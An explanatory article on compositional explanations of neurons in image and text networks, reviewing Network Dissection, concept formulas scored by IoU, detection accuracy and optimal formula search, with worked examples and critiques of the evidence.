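# Testing compositional explanations of neurons at scale in image and text models

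## What does a compositional explanation of neurons claim?

Compositional explanations are short descriptions of what goes on inside an artificial neural network. They belong to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what trained networks have learned. A network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers, each made of many small units called neurons. A neuron produces one number, its activation, for every position in the input, and it "fires" when its activation is high. In an image network, a neuron is usually one channel of a convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter across the whole picture and so produces a coarse grid of activations. In a language model, a neuron is typically a hidden unit of an MLP layer (the part of a transformer that processes each position separately), with one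 activation per token (a word or part of a word).

Training adjusts the network until its outputs are good without assigning roles to individual neurons, so anyone who wants to know what a neuron does has to find out afterwards. A compositional explanation may describe one neuron with a combination of concepts ("water or river, but not blue"), or it may attribute one concept, such as the idea of a weekday, to several neurons together. Both kinds of explanation grew out of attempts to match each neuron with a single word.

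### Matching a neuron with one concept

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) proposed a procedure that gives each neuron of an image network a one-word label. The procedure needs a list of concepts, which are properties that people can recognise and mark in an input, such as "water", "blue" or "wheel". It also needs a probing dataset, a set of inputs already annotated to show where each concept occurs. These inputs are used only to compare activations with the annotations, so the network need not have seen them in training.

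Their probing dataset, Broden, merges five older collections of labelled images. *Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018), which reused Broden, reports more than 60,000 images and 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but scene and texture labels apply to the full image. A pixel can carry several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Coverage is very uneven. Colours have about 59,000 sample images each on average, while scenes have 38.

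The matching starts with a run of every image through the network, during which the researchers record all activations of one neuron. They look for the threshold that only the top 0.5% of those activations exceed, counted over all images and all positions. Because the grid of activations is much coarser than the photograph, they stretch it to the size of the image by interpolating between neighbouring values, and mark every pixel where the stretched map reaches the threshold. The marked pixels are the neuron's mask. Then they compare this mask with the mask of each concept by intersection over union, or IoU:

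IoU = (pixels where the neuron fires and the concept is present) ÷ (pixels where at least one of the two is the case)

The IoU is 1 if the two masks coincide and 0 if they never overlap. The intersection and union are each totalled over the whole dataset before dividing, so large regions affect the IoU more than small ones. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the neuron's label, and Bau and colleagues count the neuron as a detector for that concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

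That bar is low partly because the activation threshold keeps the neuron's mask small. If the mask covers 0.5% of the pixels and the concept covers 5%, the IoU can be at most 0.1, even if the neuron never fires outside the concept. Bau and colleagues also checked their labels with human raters, using a version of AlexNet, an early image network, trained to recognise places. For the neurons in the last convolutional layer that people could interpret, the raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, against 91% of labels written by people. At the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%. The raters judged only the image patches with the highest activations, so they didn't test whether the labels fit weaker activations.

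The label, too, describes only the top 0.5% of activations. In many images that contain a concept, Fong and Vedaldi found no overlap between the concept and the mask of its best-matching neuron, often because no activation passed the threshold. The method also always returns a best-matching concept, however poor the fit, and it can't return a concept that is missing from the probing dataset.

### Neurons with several meanings

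Labelling neurons one at a time makes sense only if a single neuron is a natural thing to describe. Bau and colleagues tested this by rotating a layer, which means replacing its 256 neurons with 256 random mixtures of them that together hold the same information. The rotated layer had detectors for 80% fewer distinct concepts. So single neurons match human concepts far more often than random mixtures do.

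Neurons and concepts do not correspond one to one. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a neuron in the image network InceptionV1 that fires for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Visualisations of what excites it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle property that cats and cars might share. A neuron that fires for several unrelated concepts like this is called polysemantic. Network Dissection would label it with only the concept that overlaps most with its activations.

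A concept can likewise spread over many neurons. Fong and Vedaldi argue that at least some concepts must rely on combinations of neurons, because a layer has far fewer channels than there are concepts in a busy scene. For each concept, they trained a weighted combination of all the neurons in a layer to mark the pixels showing that concept, then scored it on held-out images. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, the combination did at least as well as the best single neuron for 75.7% of concepts. Most of the exceptions were concepts with few examples or very small objects, for which training went badly.

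It is less clear why concepts end up sharing neurons. A popular explanation is superposition, the idea that a network packs more features into a layer than the layer has dimensions. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class this as a hypothesis. They note that polysemantic neurons do not prove it, since they can arise even when there are enough neurons for every feature. The cause matters less for testing explanations than the fact that many neurons take more than one word to describe and many concepts take more than one neuron to account for.

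### Joining concepts to describe one neuron

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps the masks and the IoU of Network Dissection but allows the label to be a concept formula, which joins several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The length of a formula is the number of concepts in it, so "(water OR river) AND NOT blue", the paper's formula for unit 483 in the last convolutional layer of the image network ResNet-18, has length three. The same method works for text, with sentences in place of pixels and concepts such as "contains the word *nobody*".

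The connectives act on the masks pixel by pixel. OR keeps the pixels that either mask covers, AND keeps only those that both cover, and AND NOT removes the second mask's pixels from the first. In an invented example with a strip of ten pixels, pixels 1 and 2 show blue water, 3 and 4 muddy water, 5 and 6 a grey river, 7 and 8 blue sky, 9 wet pavement and 10 grass. To keep the sums simple, no pixel has both the "water" and the "river" label.

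| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| river | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| blue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (water OR river) AND NOT blue | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| neuron fires | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The formula and the neuron overlap on pixels 3, 4 and 5, and together they cover pixels 3, 4, 5, 6 and 9, so the IoU is 3/5, or 0.6. The IoU would be 2/6, or 0.33, for "water" alone and 3/7, or 0.43, for "water OR river".

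Pixel 9 is still unexplained. Adding "OR pavement" raises the IoU to 4/5. The score is the same whether the neuron also responds to wet pavement or fired there once for an unrelated reason and the dataset happened to have a label for that spot.

OR has a further ambiguity. It can list unrelated things that excite a polysemantic neuron, or it can paraphrase one thing that the dataset has no label for. Mu and Andreas give the example of a neuron that detects vertical rails, whose explanation is "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". A more flexible list of concepts can help. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces the human annotations with masks from a model, so that users can add or remove concepts as they go, but the model's labelling errors then need checking too.

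With more than a thousand concepts, there are too many formulas to try them all. La Rosa and Gilpin (2026), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, estimate that an exhaustive search in Mu and Andreas's setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations. Mu and Andreas instead use beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas, extends each by one concept, scores the results and again keeps the best ten. La Rosa and Gilpin built an algorithm that finds the highest-scoring formula, given the usual restrictions on its form. They found that 10–40% of beam-search explanations scored below that optimum when concepts overlap. A published formula is therefore one of several good descriptions, and sometimes another formula would have scored higher.

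### Joining neurons to carry one feature

Explanations based on neuron sets start from a feature, something the network represents, rather than from a neuron. They name the neurons that together represent that feature. Olah and colleagues treat features as directions, meaning weighted sums of the neurons in a layer. A single neuron is the case where all the weights but one are zero. Barez and colleagues link a feature to a concept only if its activation predicts the concept and makes a causal difference to how the concept shows up in the network's behaviour.

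*Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) looks for such sets in language models by splitting a large table of activations into a few recurring patterns. Its clearest example is the days of the week. The features for Monday to Sunday share a core of neurons, and each day also has some exclusive neurons. When the researchers gave GPT-2 Large the prompt "I think that" and amplified the core, the scores for all seven day names rose by between 4.7 and 6.0 logits (the raw scores from which a model computes its probabilities for the next token). Amplifying Sunday's exclusive neurons raised the score for "Sunday" by 2.6 logits and lowered the scores for the other six days. Thursday's exclusive neurons were less selective and also raised the score for "Wednesday" a little.

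Different evidence counts against a concept formula for one neuron and a claim about a set of neurons. The formula "This neuron fires for water or river that is not blue" is false if the neuron also fires for lawns. It stays true if forty other neurons respond to water too, and Mu and Andreas accept that descriptions of single neurons cannot detect concepts spread over several. The claim "These neurons together carry *weekday*" can still be true if one of them also fires for football scores. It is doubtful if half the set carries *weekday* equally well, or if any other set of the same size would.

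### What it means for an explanation to hold

People who report that an explanation holds may mean any of six things, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for another.

1. It fits the data used to find it. The 0.6 in the worked example is a score of this sort. It is the easiest to obtain, because the search picked the formula for having a high score on exactly those pixels.

2. It predicts activations on held-out data, that is, on inputs that played no part in finding it. Fong and Vedaldi choose the best neuron for a concept on one part of Broden and report its IoU on another part. Network Dissection made no such split.

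3. It beats a simpler description. For a formula the rival is a shorter formula, such as plain "water"; for a neuron set it is the best single neuron. If "water" predicts new images just as well, the other two concepts are decoration.

4. No control matches it. A control is a comparison that shows what score would arise without a real match, for instance from shuffled labels or an untrained network. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, paired explanations with randomly chosen neurons. For neuron sets, Barez and colleagues recommend random components of matched size.

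5. It predicts the effect of interventions. A neuron may fire for years such as "2003" while the network makes no use of it when it reasons about years. Huang and colleagues propose a test with prompts of the form "The year after 2023 is": they swap in the activation that the neuron has for a different year and see whether the answer changes to match. They examined explanations of neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL that had scored very well at predicting activations, and found little or no causal effect. Mu and Andreas themselves warn against reading their formulas as causal proof.

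6. It does all this for most neurons. Barez and colleagues complain that published results often rest on carefully selected examples and omit failures and coverage. Selection can also enter through the pictures. When Fong and Vedaldi sampled images from the whole range of overlap scores instead of showing only the strongest activations, the masks of single neurons made sense only towards the top of the range. Huang and colleagues drew their 300 neurons from the 0.6% with the best-scoring explanations, out of about 300,000. That makes their poor results more damaging, since these were the favourable cases. Good results on the same sample would have revealed very little about the other 99.4%.

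## What did the first study measure across whole layers?

Mu and Andreas introduced concept formulas in 2020 with a study of two networks, one that recognises scenes in photographs and one that compares pairs of sentences. They computed some results for every usable neuron in a layer, judged others by eye on a sample, and illustrated the rest with a few chosen examples.

### The image network and the search

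The image network is a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, a large collection of photographs sorted by type of scene. Mu and Andreas examined all 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer, whose output the network uses to score each type of scene. They probed the neurons with images from ADE20k, one of the collections inside Broden, with labels for 1,105 concepts covering scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours. As in Network Dissection, they counted a neuron as firing when its activation was in the top 0.5% of its values.

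The beam search starts by scoring every concept on its own. For unit 483, Mu and Andreas report an IoU of 0.14 for "water" and 0.08 for "river". Each later step joins the ten best candidates to every concept, which makes about 33,000 new formulas to score. For unit 483, "water OR river" scored 0.15, and adding "AND NOT blue" brought the score to 0.16. So the paper's best-known formula beats plain "water" by 0.02. (A later figure in the same paper gives the full formula 0.13.)

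Because the search keeps ten candidates, a formula that scores poorly at first may still be chosen, but the search can't revise an early choice. With a beam of five and up to three concepts, it missed the formula found by La Rosa and Gilpin's optimal algorithm for 9% of neurons in a ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161, another image network. The loss in score was small. For the affected ResNet-18 neurons, the mean IoU was 0.073, compared with an optimum of 0.077.

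A formula's wording can change without changing its score. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset contains no such scenes. The optimal algorithm attached the exception to "flower" alone and got the same IoU. The shortcomings of beam search therefore affect layer averages fairly little, but conclusions drawn from the exact logic of a single formula need caution.

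### The sentence network

The second network performs natural language inference. It takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies their relationship as entailment, contradiction or neutral. In one of Mu and Andreas's examples, the premise is that a woman in a light blue jacket is riding a bike. This entails that a woman in a jacket is riding a bike and contradicts the claim that she is riding a bus. The claim that she is riding to the store is neutral, because the premise doesn't specify her destination.

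The network learned the task from the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which has 570,000 sentence pairs. The network encodes each sentence separately, then passes both encodings, their product and their difference through two layers of 1,024 neurons. Mu and Andreas studied the second of these layers, using 10,000 validation pairs as the probing dataset. Their concepts included the 2,000 most common words and a set of part-of-speech tags, each with one version for the premise and one for the hypothesis. Four more concepts described how many words the two sentences share. They added an operator, NEIGHBORS, that stands for the five words closest in meaning to a given word. Here they counted a neuron as firing whenever its activation was above zero.

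Many neurons in this layer rarely or never fire, so Mu and Andreas kept only those active on at least 500 of the 10,000 pairs. They don't state how many that left, but their appendix suggests about 75 to 80, because at a maximum length of five, three formulas occur twice and the other 96% of the distinct formulas occur once. The text results would then cover only 7% or 8% of the layer. Leaving out neurons that never fire does no harm, as there is nothing to explain, but the cut-off also removes any neuron that responds only to something specific found in, say, 3% of sentence pairs.

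### Results computed for every eligible neuron

For the 512 image neurons, the mean IoU rose 68%, from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase is almost automatic, because the search can add concepts whenever they raise the score on the same images used to calculate it. The final IoU is also low. If a neuron's mask and its formula's mask were the same size, an IoU of 0.099 would mean that about 18% of each mask overlapped the other.

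The paper's showcase example is unit 106. Its best single concept is "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula with three concepts raises the IoU to 0.12, and one with ten raises it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula lists eight kinds of sports ground and excludes football fields and railings. "Bullring" was evidently too narrow a name for a neuron that responds to sports grounds in general. But the gain of 0.12 from one concept to ten is three times the average for the layer. For unit 29, which responds to the fronts of houses, nine extra concepts raised the IoU only from 0.088 to 0.093.

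Unit 29 appears in an appendix list that gives a fairer picture than the showcase because it includes every unit from 0 to 39. With one concept, 14 of these 40 neurons score below 0.04, the threshold Bau and colleagues used for calling a neuron a detector. With three concepts, only units 34 and 35 score below it, and they still do with ten. This is the paper's best evidence that formulas help with ordinary neurons as well as striking ones, although Bau and colleagues chose the threshold for single concepts, and a formula with several concepts has more chances to reach it.

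Mu and Andreas also counted how often different neurons receive the same description. With single concepts, each label that was used described 2.6 image neurons on average, and 15 neurons were all called "pool table". At length three, 97% of the formulas described only one neuron, and at length ten all of them did. Mu and Andreas take this as a sign of "significant specialization" among neurons, but it is weak evidence. There are so many possible ten-concept formulas that two neurons with nearly the same behaviour would almost always get different ones. For instance, units 3 and 17 have different formulas, but both include auditoriums, indoor cinemas, theatres, silver screens and conference centres.

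In the sentence network, IoU also rises with formula length and is still rising past 30 concepts. The appendix lists the first 25 eligible neurons not already shown in the paper, again without selection, and their five-concept formulas mostly score between 0.13 and 0.42. These scores can't be compared with the image scores, because a text neuron has to fire on at least 5% of inputs, while an image neuron fires on 0.5% of pixels by construction. A high score also doesn't guarantee an informative formula. One of the highest in the paper, 0.586, belongs to unit 473, whose behaviour the authors label "unclear". Its formula requires a noun in the premise and a hypothesis that contains none of the words "sleeping", "alone" and "nobody", which is true of nearly any pair of sentences.

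### Why the correlation with accuracy changes sign

Mu and Andreas then tested whether the network is more accurate on inputs that activate well-described neurons. For each neuron, they measured how often the network correctly classifies the inputs that make it fire. Accuracy rose with IoU across image neurons (r = 0.31, with formulas of up to ten concepts) but fell across text neurons (r = −0.60, with formulas of up to three). IoU therefore accounts for about 10% of the variation in accuracy between image neurons and 36% between text neurons (r²).

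The authors attribute the change of sign to the concepts available for describing neurons. The image concepts are things that help people recognise a scene, and many are names of scenes. A neuron that overlaps well with "auditorium" is likely to fire on auditoriums, and the network's task is to name the scene. The text concepts are words, parts of speech and word overlap, none of which can express whether one sentence follows from another. If such simple properties describe a neuron well, it is probably following a shortcut.

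SNLI offers shortcuts. Crowd workers wrote its hypotheses, and *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) suggests that the framing of the task led to telltale patterns, such as a "not" in sentences meant to contradict the premise. A classifier can exploit these patterns without using the premise. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), one that uses only which words occur in the hypothesis reached 64% accuracy on SNLI, and a fine-tuned language model reached 72%, while guessing among the three possible answers would get about a third right. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top word cues for contradiction. Unit 39 in Mu and Andreas's network fits this well, since its formula begins with "nobody" in the hypothesis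 and has an IoU of 0.465.

That makes the shortcut explanation plausible, but it isn't obvious that accuracy should drop when a shortcut neuron fires. On SNLI's own validation pairs, a shortcut usually gives the right answer, which is why the network learned it. The unselected list also has few neurons like unit 39 near the top. Its highest-scoring formulas are about nouns, prepositions and absent words, and neurons with such broad formulas probably fire on a large share of the data. Accuracy when one of these neurons fires will be close to the network's overall average, whereas accuracy when a rarely firing neuron fires can be well above it. Differences in firing rate could therefore produce some of the negative correlation. Mu and Andreas don't report the correlation with firing rate held constant, which would settle this. Neither correlation shows what a neuron contributes to accuracy,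 because they never removed one to measure the effect.

### What the authors judged by eye

IoU doesn't measure whether the concepts in a formula belong together, so Mu and Andreas drew 128 of the 512 image neurons at random and inspected them along with their ten-concept formulas. They judged 88 (69%) to have learned a meaningful combination and 40 (31%) to be polysemantic.

| Judgement | Neurons | Example (up to three concepts) |
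|---|---|---|
| Meaningful, and the words are related | 50 | sink OR bathtub OR toilet |
| Meaningful, but only the appearance is shared | 28 | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape (vertical rails) |
| Meaningful, a narrower version of a concept | 10 | attic AND NOT floor AND NOT bed |
| Polysemantic | 40 | operating room OR castle OR bathroom |

Because the sample is random, the split should hold for the rest of the layer to within about eight percentage points. The list of units 0 to 39 has 27 neurons judged meaningful and 13 (32.5%) judged polysemantic, so the random sample's split was evidently not due to luck.

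It is harder to tell how far the judgements can be trusted, because the paper gives no written criteria, second group of raters or figure for agreement. The raters also saw the formulas alongside the neurons, which may have made the images seem more coherent. Some judgements could easily have gone the other way. The formulas for units 3 and 17 both include auditoriums and cinemas, but unit 3 was labelled "screens" (related words) and unit 17 "flat areas" (shared appearance only). Unit 5, with "slum OR toilet OR pantry", was accepted as a detector of debris, while unit 34, with children's rooms, dormitories and youth hostels, was classed as polysemantic because it responds to "beds and shelves". The 69% is best read as two researchers' impression of a fair sample. It is also separate from IoU, since unit 5 counts as meaningful with a score of 0.074.

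### The copy-paste examples

The last part of the study tries to use the formulas to fool the networks. For a given scene, Mu and Andreas looked up the neurons with the largest weights towards it and picked one whose formula contained something out of place. Then they edited a photograph to match or break that formula. They also showed each edited picture to three other networks trained on Places365: AlexNet, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161. Mu and Andreas give these results:

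| Edit | Formula it targets | ResNet-18 | The other three networks, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn the water blue | (water OR river) AND NOT blue | swimming hole → grotto | grotto, grotto, hot spring |
| Paste an igloo into a corridor | martial arts gym OR ice OR fountain | corridor → clean room | alcove, igloo, corridor |
| Paste a cradle into a street | cradle OR autobus OR fire escape | street → fire escape | street, cradle, fire escape |
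| Paste laundry machines into a forest path | washer OR laundromat OR viaduct | forest path → viaduct | viaduct, viaduct, laundromat |

All four edits worked on the ResNet-18 that the formulas came from. On the other networks, pasting in the three objects produced the intended scene in three of nine attempts. Mu and Andreas interpret the successes on other networks as signs of a bias in the training photographs, and the igloo case as a quirk of this ResNet-18.

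The four text examples are less uniform. For unit 39, the authors changed the hypothesis "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking". The correct answer changed from entailment to neutral, but the network switched from entailment to contradiction, as the neuron's weights would suggest. Adding "near a couch" to another hypothesis, to activate a neuron for couch-related words, had the same result. In the other two examples, they edited the premise so that the correct answer changed, but the network kept its old answer. The words that activate the neuron were already in the hypothesis, so these edits don't test whether adding them has any effect.

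Mu and Andreas report these eight cases without saying how many edits they tried or how many failed. In the paper's public NeurIPS reviews, one reviewer made the same complaint, finding the examples tantalising but seeing "no large-scale measurements, tables, or graphs" and not knowing what to make of them. Another reviewer pointed out that the paper had no experiments with end users, although its abstract promises them an accessible tool.

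A third reviewer asked whether the size and position of the pasted object matter, and the published appendix tests this on the three pasted images. If the object is too small, the predicted scene doesn't change. Otherwise, Mu and Andreas call the igloo "quite reliable" and the cradle less so, but they give no success rates. The test shows that the igloo result doesn't depend on one lucky placement, though it adds no new photographs, neurons or scenes.

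Even a high success rate wouldn't show how much the individual neuron contributed. Pasting an igloo into a corridor can change the activation of all 512 neurons in the layer, and any of them might push the network towards "clean room". Since the network's scene scores are weighted sums over this layer, the authors could have calculated how much of the change came from the targeted neuron, or held that neuron at its old value and run the edited picture again. They did neither, so their own warning against treating a formula as causal proof applies here too. They add that a missing explanation doesn't prove that the model fails to encode a concept.

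## Do longer formulas explain more or only score higher?

Researchers search for the concept formula with the highest IoU and then use the same IoU to judge the result, so the longer formulas that Mu and Andreas allowed could not have scored lower than the shorter ones. The more easily a concept with little connection to a neuron can raise the score, the less we can learn about the neurons from the higher scores.

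### When an extra concept raises the score

Suppose a neuron fires on N pixels. A pixel in the formula's mask is a hit if the neuron fires there and a miss if it doesn't. The union of the two masks contains all N firing pixels plus the misses, so with H hits and M misses

IoU = H ÷ (N + M)

Now add a second concept with OR, and assume that it is disjoint from the first, meaning that no pixel has both labels. It brings h hits and m misses of its own:

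new IoU = (H + h) ÷ (N + M + m)

Multiplying out, the new score is higher than the old one exactly when h × (N + M) is greater than H × m, or

h ÷ m > H ÷ (N + M)

The right-hand side is the current IoU. An added concept therefore raises the score whenever its ratio of hits to misses exceeds that IoU. If the two concepts overlap, the rule still holds when h and m count only the pixels that the second concept adds.

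Suppose a neuron has 1,000 active pixels. Concept A covers 800 pixels, with 200 hits and 600 misses, so its IoU is 200/1,600, or 0.125. Concept B covers 100 other pixels, with 40 hits and 60 misses. Its ratio of hits to misses is 0.67, well above A's IoU, so "A OR B" scores higher than A alone, at 240/1,660, or about 0.145. That is a 16% increase from adding a concept that covers only 4% of the neuron's active pixels. B would still raise the score with 12 hits and 88 misses, a ratio of 0.136, even though the neuron would be inactive on 88% of B's pixels.

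The condition is easy to meet when the starting score is low. At an IoU of 0.059, the average for single concepts in the image layer Mu and Andreas tested, a new concept needs hits on only 5.6% of its pixels, compared with a third at an IoU of 0.5.

An image neuron fires on 0.5% of all pixels, so a concept chosen at random would usually fail even the easier test. But the search tries more than a thousand concepts, and many of them are rare. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco, 2021) excludes concepts with fewer than five examples, which removes only 12 of 1,105 and leaves those with exactly five available to the search. If such a concept takes up about the same area in each of five pictures, and the neuron happens to cover it in one, the ratio of covered to uncovered area is 1/4. That is enough to raise any IoU below 0.25.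 The gain from such a small concept is small, but a ten-concept formula can include several.

Text neurons can fire much more often, which makes the test even easier to pass. If a neuron fires on 30% of sentence pairs, an unrelated word will have a ratio of about 30/70, or 0.43. Adding that word tends to raise any IoU below 0.43. This may partly explain why scores in Mu and Andreas's sentence network were still rising past 30 concepts.

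For AND NOT, the condition is reversed. Removing a region from the mask raises the IoU if the region's ratio of hits to misses is below the current IoU. When the IoU is low, the region has to be almost free of hits, so formulas for low-scoring neurons should tend to use OR. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, did find that most of the three-concept formulas for their ResNet-18 use OR.

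A higher IoU on the search images can't distinguish a concept the neuron responds to from one it overlapped with in a few pictures. Telling them apart requires a different score or different images, preferably both. The added concepts may still be correct, and those for Mu and Andreas's sports-ground neuron seem to fit it well.

### A score that does not reward length

Makinwa and colleagues tried a different score. Their detection accuracy counts images instead of pixels:

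detection accuracy = (images in which the neuron's mask overlaps the formula's mask) ÷ (images in which the formula's mask is not empty)

For detection accuracy, one shared pixel counts as an overlap. If a formula applies somewhere in 50 images and the neuron's mask overlaps that region in 30 of them, the detection accuracy is 0.6. The score measures how consistently the neuron responds when the described thing is in the image, regardless of how well the mask covers it.

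Extra concepts affect detection accuracy differently from IoU. If two concepts never appear in the same image, the detection accuracy of "A OR B" is the average of their separate values, weighted by the number of images each appears in. Adding B to A then raises detection accuracy only if the neuron detects B more consistently than A. To raise IoU, B only has to exceed a threshold that is often below 0.1.

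Makinwa and colleagues compared the best single concept with a three-concept formula for every neuron in the final layer of four networks, all trained on Places365. The search still used IoU. The percentages are shares of the layer's neurons:

| Network | Neurons | Formula has higher IoU | Formula has higher detection accuracy | Single concept has higher detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
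| ResNet-18 | 512 | 99.8% | 43.2% | 56.5% |
| AlexNet | 256 | 100% | 60.9% | 37.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 99.95% | 45.3% | 53.8% |
| DenseNet-161 | 2,208 | 99.95% | 42.8% | 56.5% |

The remaining neurons are ties. The IoU column contains almost no information about the neurons because the search nearly guarantees that result. The next column is more informative, showing that in three of the four networks, most neurons respond less consistently to what the formula describes than to the single concept. When Makinwa and colleagues let the formulas for ResNet-18 grow to ten concepts, average IoU kept rising while average detection accuracy generally fell.

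The single concept may still not be the better description. Detection accuracy doesn't count activations outside the description, so it favours narrow labels, and a neuron that fires for both cats and cars could score very well as a "cat" neuron. But the comparison does show that the formulas' near-perfect record on IoU can't be taken as evidence that they describe nearly every neuron better.

La Rosa and colleagues scored single concepts and three-concept formulas on several measures. In ResNet-18, mean IoU rose from 0.05 to 0.08. The share of a neuron's activations that fall inside the description's mask rose only from 0.14 to 0.15, and the share of the mask's pixels on which the neuron fires rose from 0.15 to 0.18. IoU could rise by 60% because it is low whenever either share is low, and many single labels are much higher on one share than the other. A scene label, for example, covers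 whole pictures, but the neuron fires on only a small part of them. The formulas vary less from neuron to neuron on both shares, which suggests that some of the gain in IoU comes from a better balance between the two. The formulas do improve on single concepts, but by less than the 60% rise in IoU would suggest.

In the same study, the image-level score, called "samples coverage", fell from 0.58 to 0.53 in ResNet-18 and from 0.32 to 0.22 in a random sample of 50 AlexNet neurons. The AlexNet result seems to conflict with the 61% in the table. Both can be true if scores fell sharply for the neurons that did worse, but the small sample may also explain the discrepancy.

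Some formulas have a high IoU but explain almost nothing about the neuron. La Rosa and colleagues divided each neuron's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a separate formula for each range. In ResNet-18, formulas for the weakest range had the highest mean IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the strongest. The weakest range's formulas were mostly lists of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", and untrained networks produced the same kind of list.

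### Using detection accuracy to choose or to stop

If detection accuracy is a fairer way to judge formula length, the search could perhaps use it directly. Makinwa and colleagues tried this in two ways on ResNet-18. In the first, the beam still kept the formulas with the highest IoU, but the search picked the one with the highest detection accuracy and continued until that score stopped improving. The search returned a single concept for 438 of the 512 neurons (86%).

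To judge the result, the researchers measured how accurately the network classifies images on which a neuron fires and its description applies. For ordinary three-concept formulas, this classification accuracy had a correlation across neurons of 0.49 with detection accuracy and 0.12 with IoU. When the researchers chose formulas by detection accuracy, its correlation with classification accuracy fell to 0.36, and they concluded against using it to choose formulas.

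The second way works better. The search still picks formulas by IoU, but it stops when the next longer formula fails to improve on the best detection accuracy so far. This leaves 245 neurons (48%) with one concept and the others with formulas of varying length, and the correlation rises to 0.53. The authors inspected the 245 by hand and judged that for 179 of them, the single concept sums up the longer formula. For the other 66, the extra concepts had not improved the score.

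The correlations are weaker support than they look. A neuron that fires in nearly every picture of one type of scene probably belongs to a scene that the network recognises easily. Its label will then have high detection accuracy, and the network will classify those pictures well, even if a better description exists. The stopping rule also ends the search at the first failure, so it misses any formula whose third concept would have made up for the second. Makinwa and colleagues suggest allowing some tolerance. Once detection accuracy controls the length of a formula, it can't be used as an independent check of that length on the same images. IoU has the same problem.

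### What a perfect search finds

Formulas might also disappoint because beam search overlooks better ones. The optimal algorithm of La Rosa and Gilpin makes it possible to check. They count the candidates as follows. With C concepts, c connectives and a maximum length of n,

candidates = sum over k from 1 to n of c^(k−1) × C × (C − 1) × … × (C − k + 1)

The product beginning with C counts the ways to choose k different concepts in order, and the power of c counts the ways to connect them. With 1,198 concepts, the connectives OR, AND and AND NOT, and a maximum length of three, there are 1,198 single concepts, 4.3 million pairs and 15.4 billion triples. Allowing a fourth concept would multiply the total by more than 3,500.

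The count includes only formulas that use each concept at most once and are built by adding one concept at a time. This excludes "(table AND kitchen) OR (chair AND garden)", which joins two pairs. "Optimal" therefore means the best formula among those allowed.

The algorithm avoids scoring most candidates by calculating, for each unfinished formula, a ceiling that no extension can exceed and a floor that some extension is sure to reach. If one formula's ceiling is below another's floor, the algorithm prunes the first formula, meaning it drops that formula and all its extensions. In the earlier example, concept A has 200 hits and 600 misses, and the neuron has 1,000 active pixels. Suppose no other concept has more than 150 hits. Then "A OR something" can have at most 350 hits, and its union can't be smaller than 1,600 pixels, so its ceiling is 350/1,600, or about 0.219. If another formula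 is sure to reach 0.22, the algorithm can skip all of the thousand-odd pairs that begin with "A OR".

Pixels with only one label help keep these limits tight. OR adds them to the mask, AND removes them, and AND NOT leaves them unchanged, so their contribution can be calculated exactly and only pixels with several labels need an estimate.

On ResNet-18 with the Broden concepts, the algorithm calculated the exact IoU of 47 formulas per neuron on average, compared with about 53,800 for plain beam search. It still took about 96 minutes per neuron, roughly as long as plain beam search, because it also estimated around a hundred million other formulas. With 25 concepts that never overlap, it took less than a tenth of a second.

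Beam search missed the optimal formula more often in AlexNet and DenseNet-161 than in ResNet-18, but the loss in IoU was just as small. For the affected neurons, the optimal formula raised mean IoU from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161. Search errors are therefore not the main reason for low scores. Even the best possible three-concept formulas for those DenseNet-161 neurons are, on average, barely above the 0.04 that Bau and colleagues required to count a neuron as a detector.

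The wording of a formula can change far more than its score. La Rosa and Gilpin list the first nine ResNet-18 neurons for which the two searches disagree, and these are four of them:

| Unit | Beam search | IoU (beam) | Optimal search | IoU (optimal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | balcony interior OR control tower OR dinette | 0.0875 | (table AND dining room) OR balcony interior | 0.1001 |
| 39 | (bed AND NOT black) OR pillow | 0.0435 | pillow OR pool table OR swimming pool | 0.0466 |
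| 41 | butcher's shop OR rubble OR meat | 0.0687 | (pink AND mountain) OR butcher's shop | 0.0691 |
| 70 | bed OR ball pit OR pillow | 0.0610 | (bed AND NOT brown) OR ball pit | 0.0611 |

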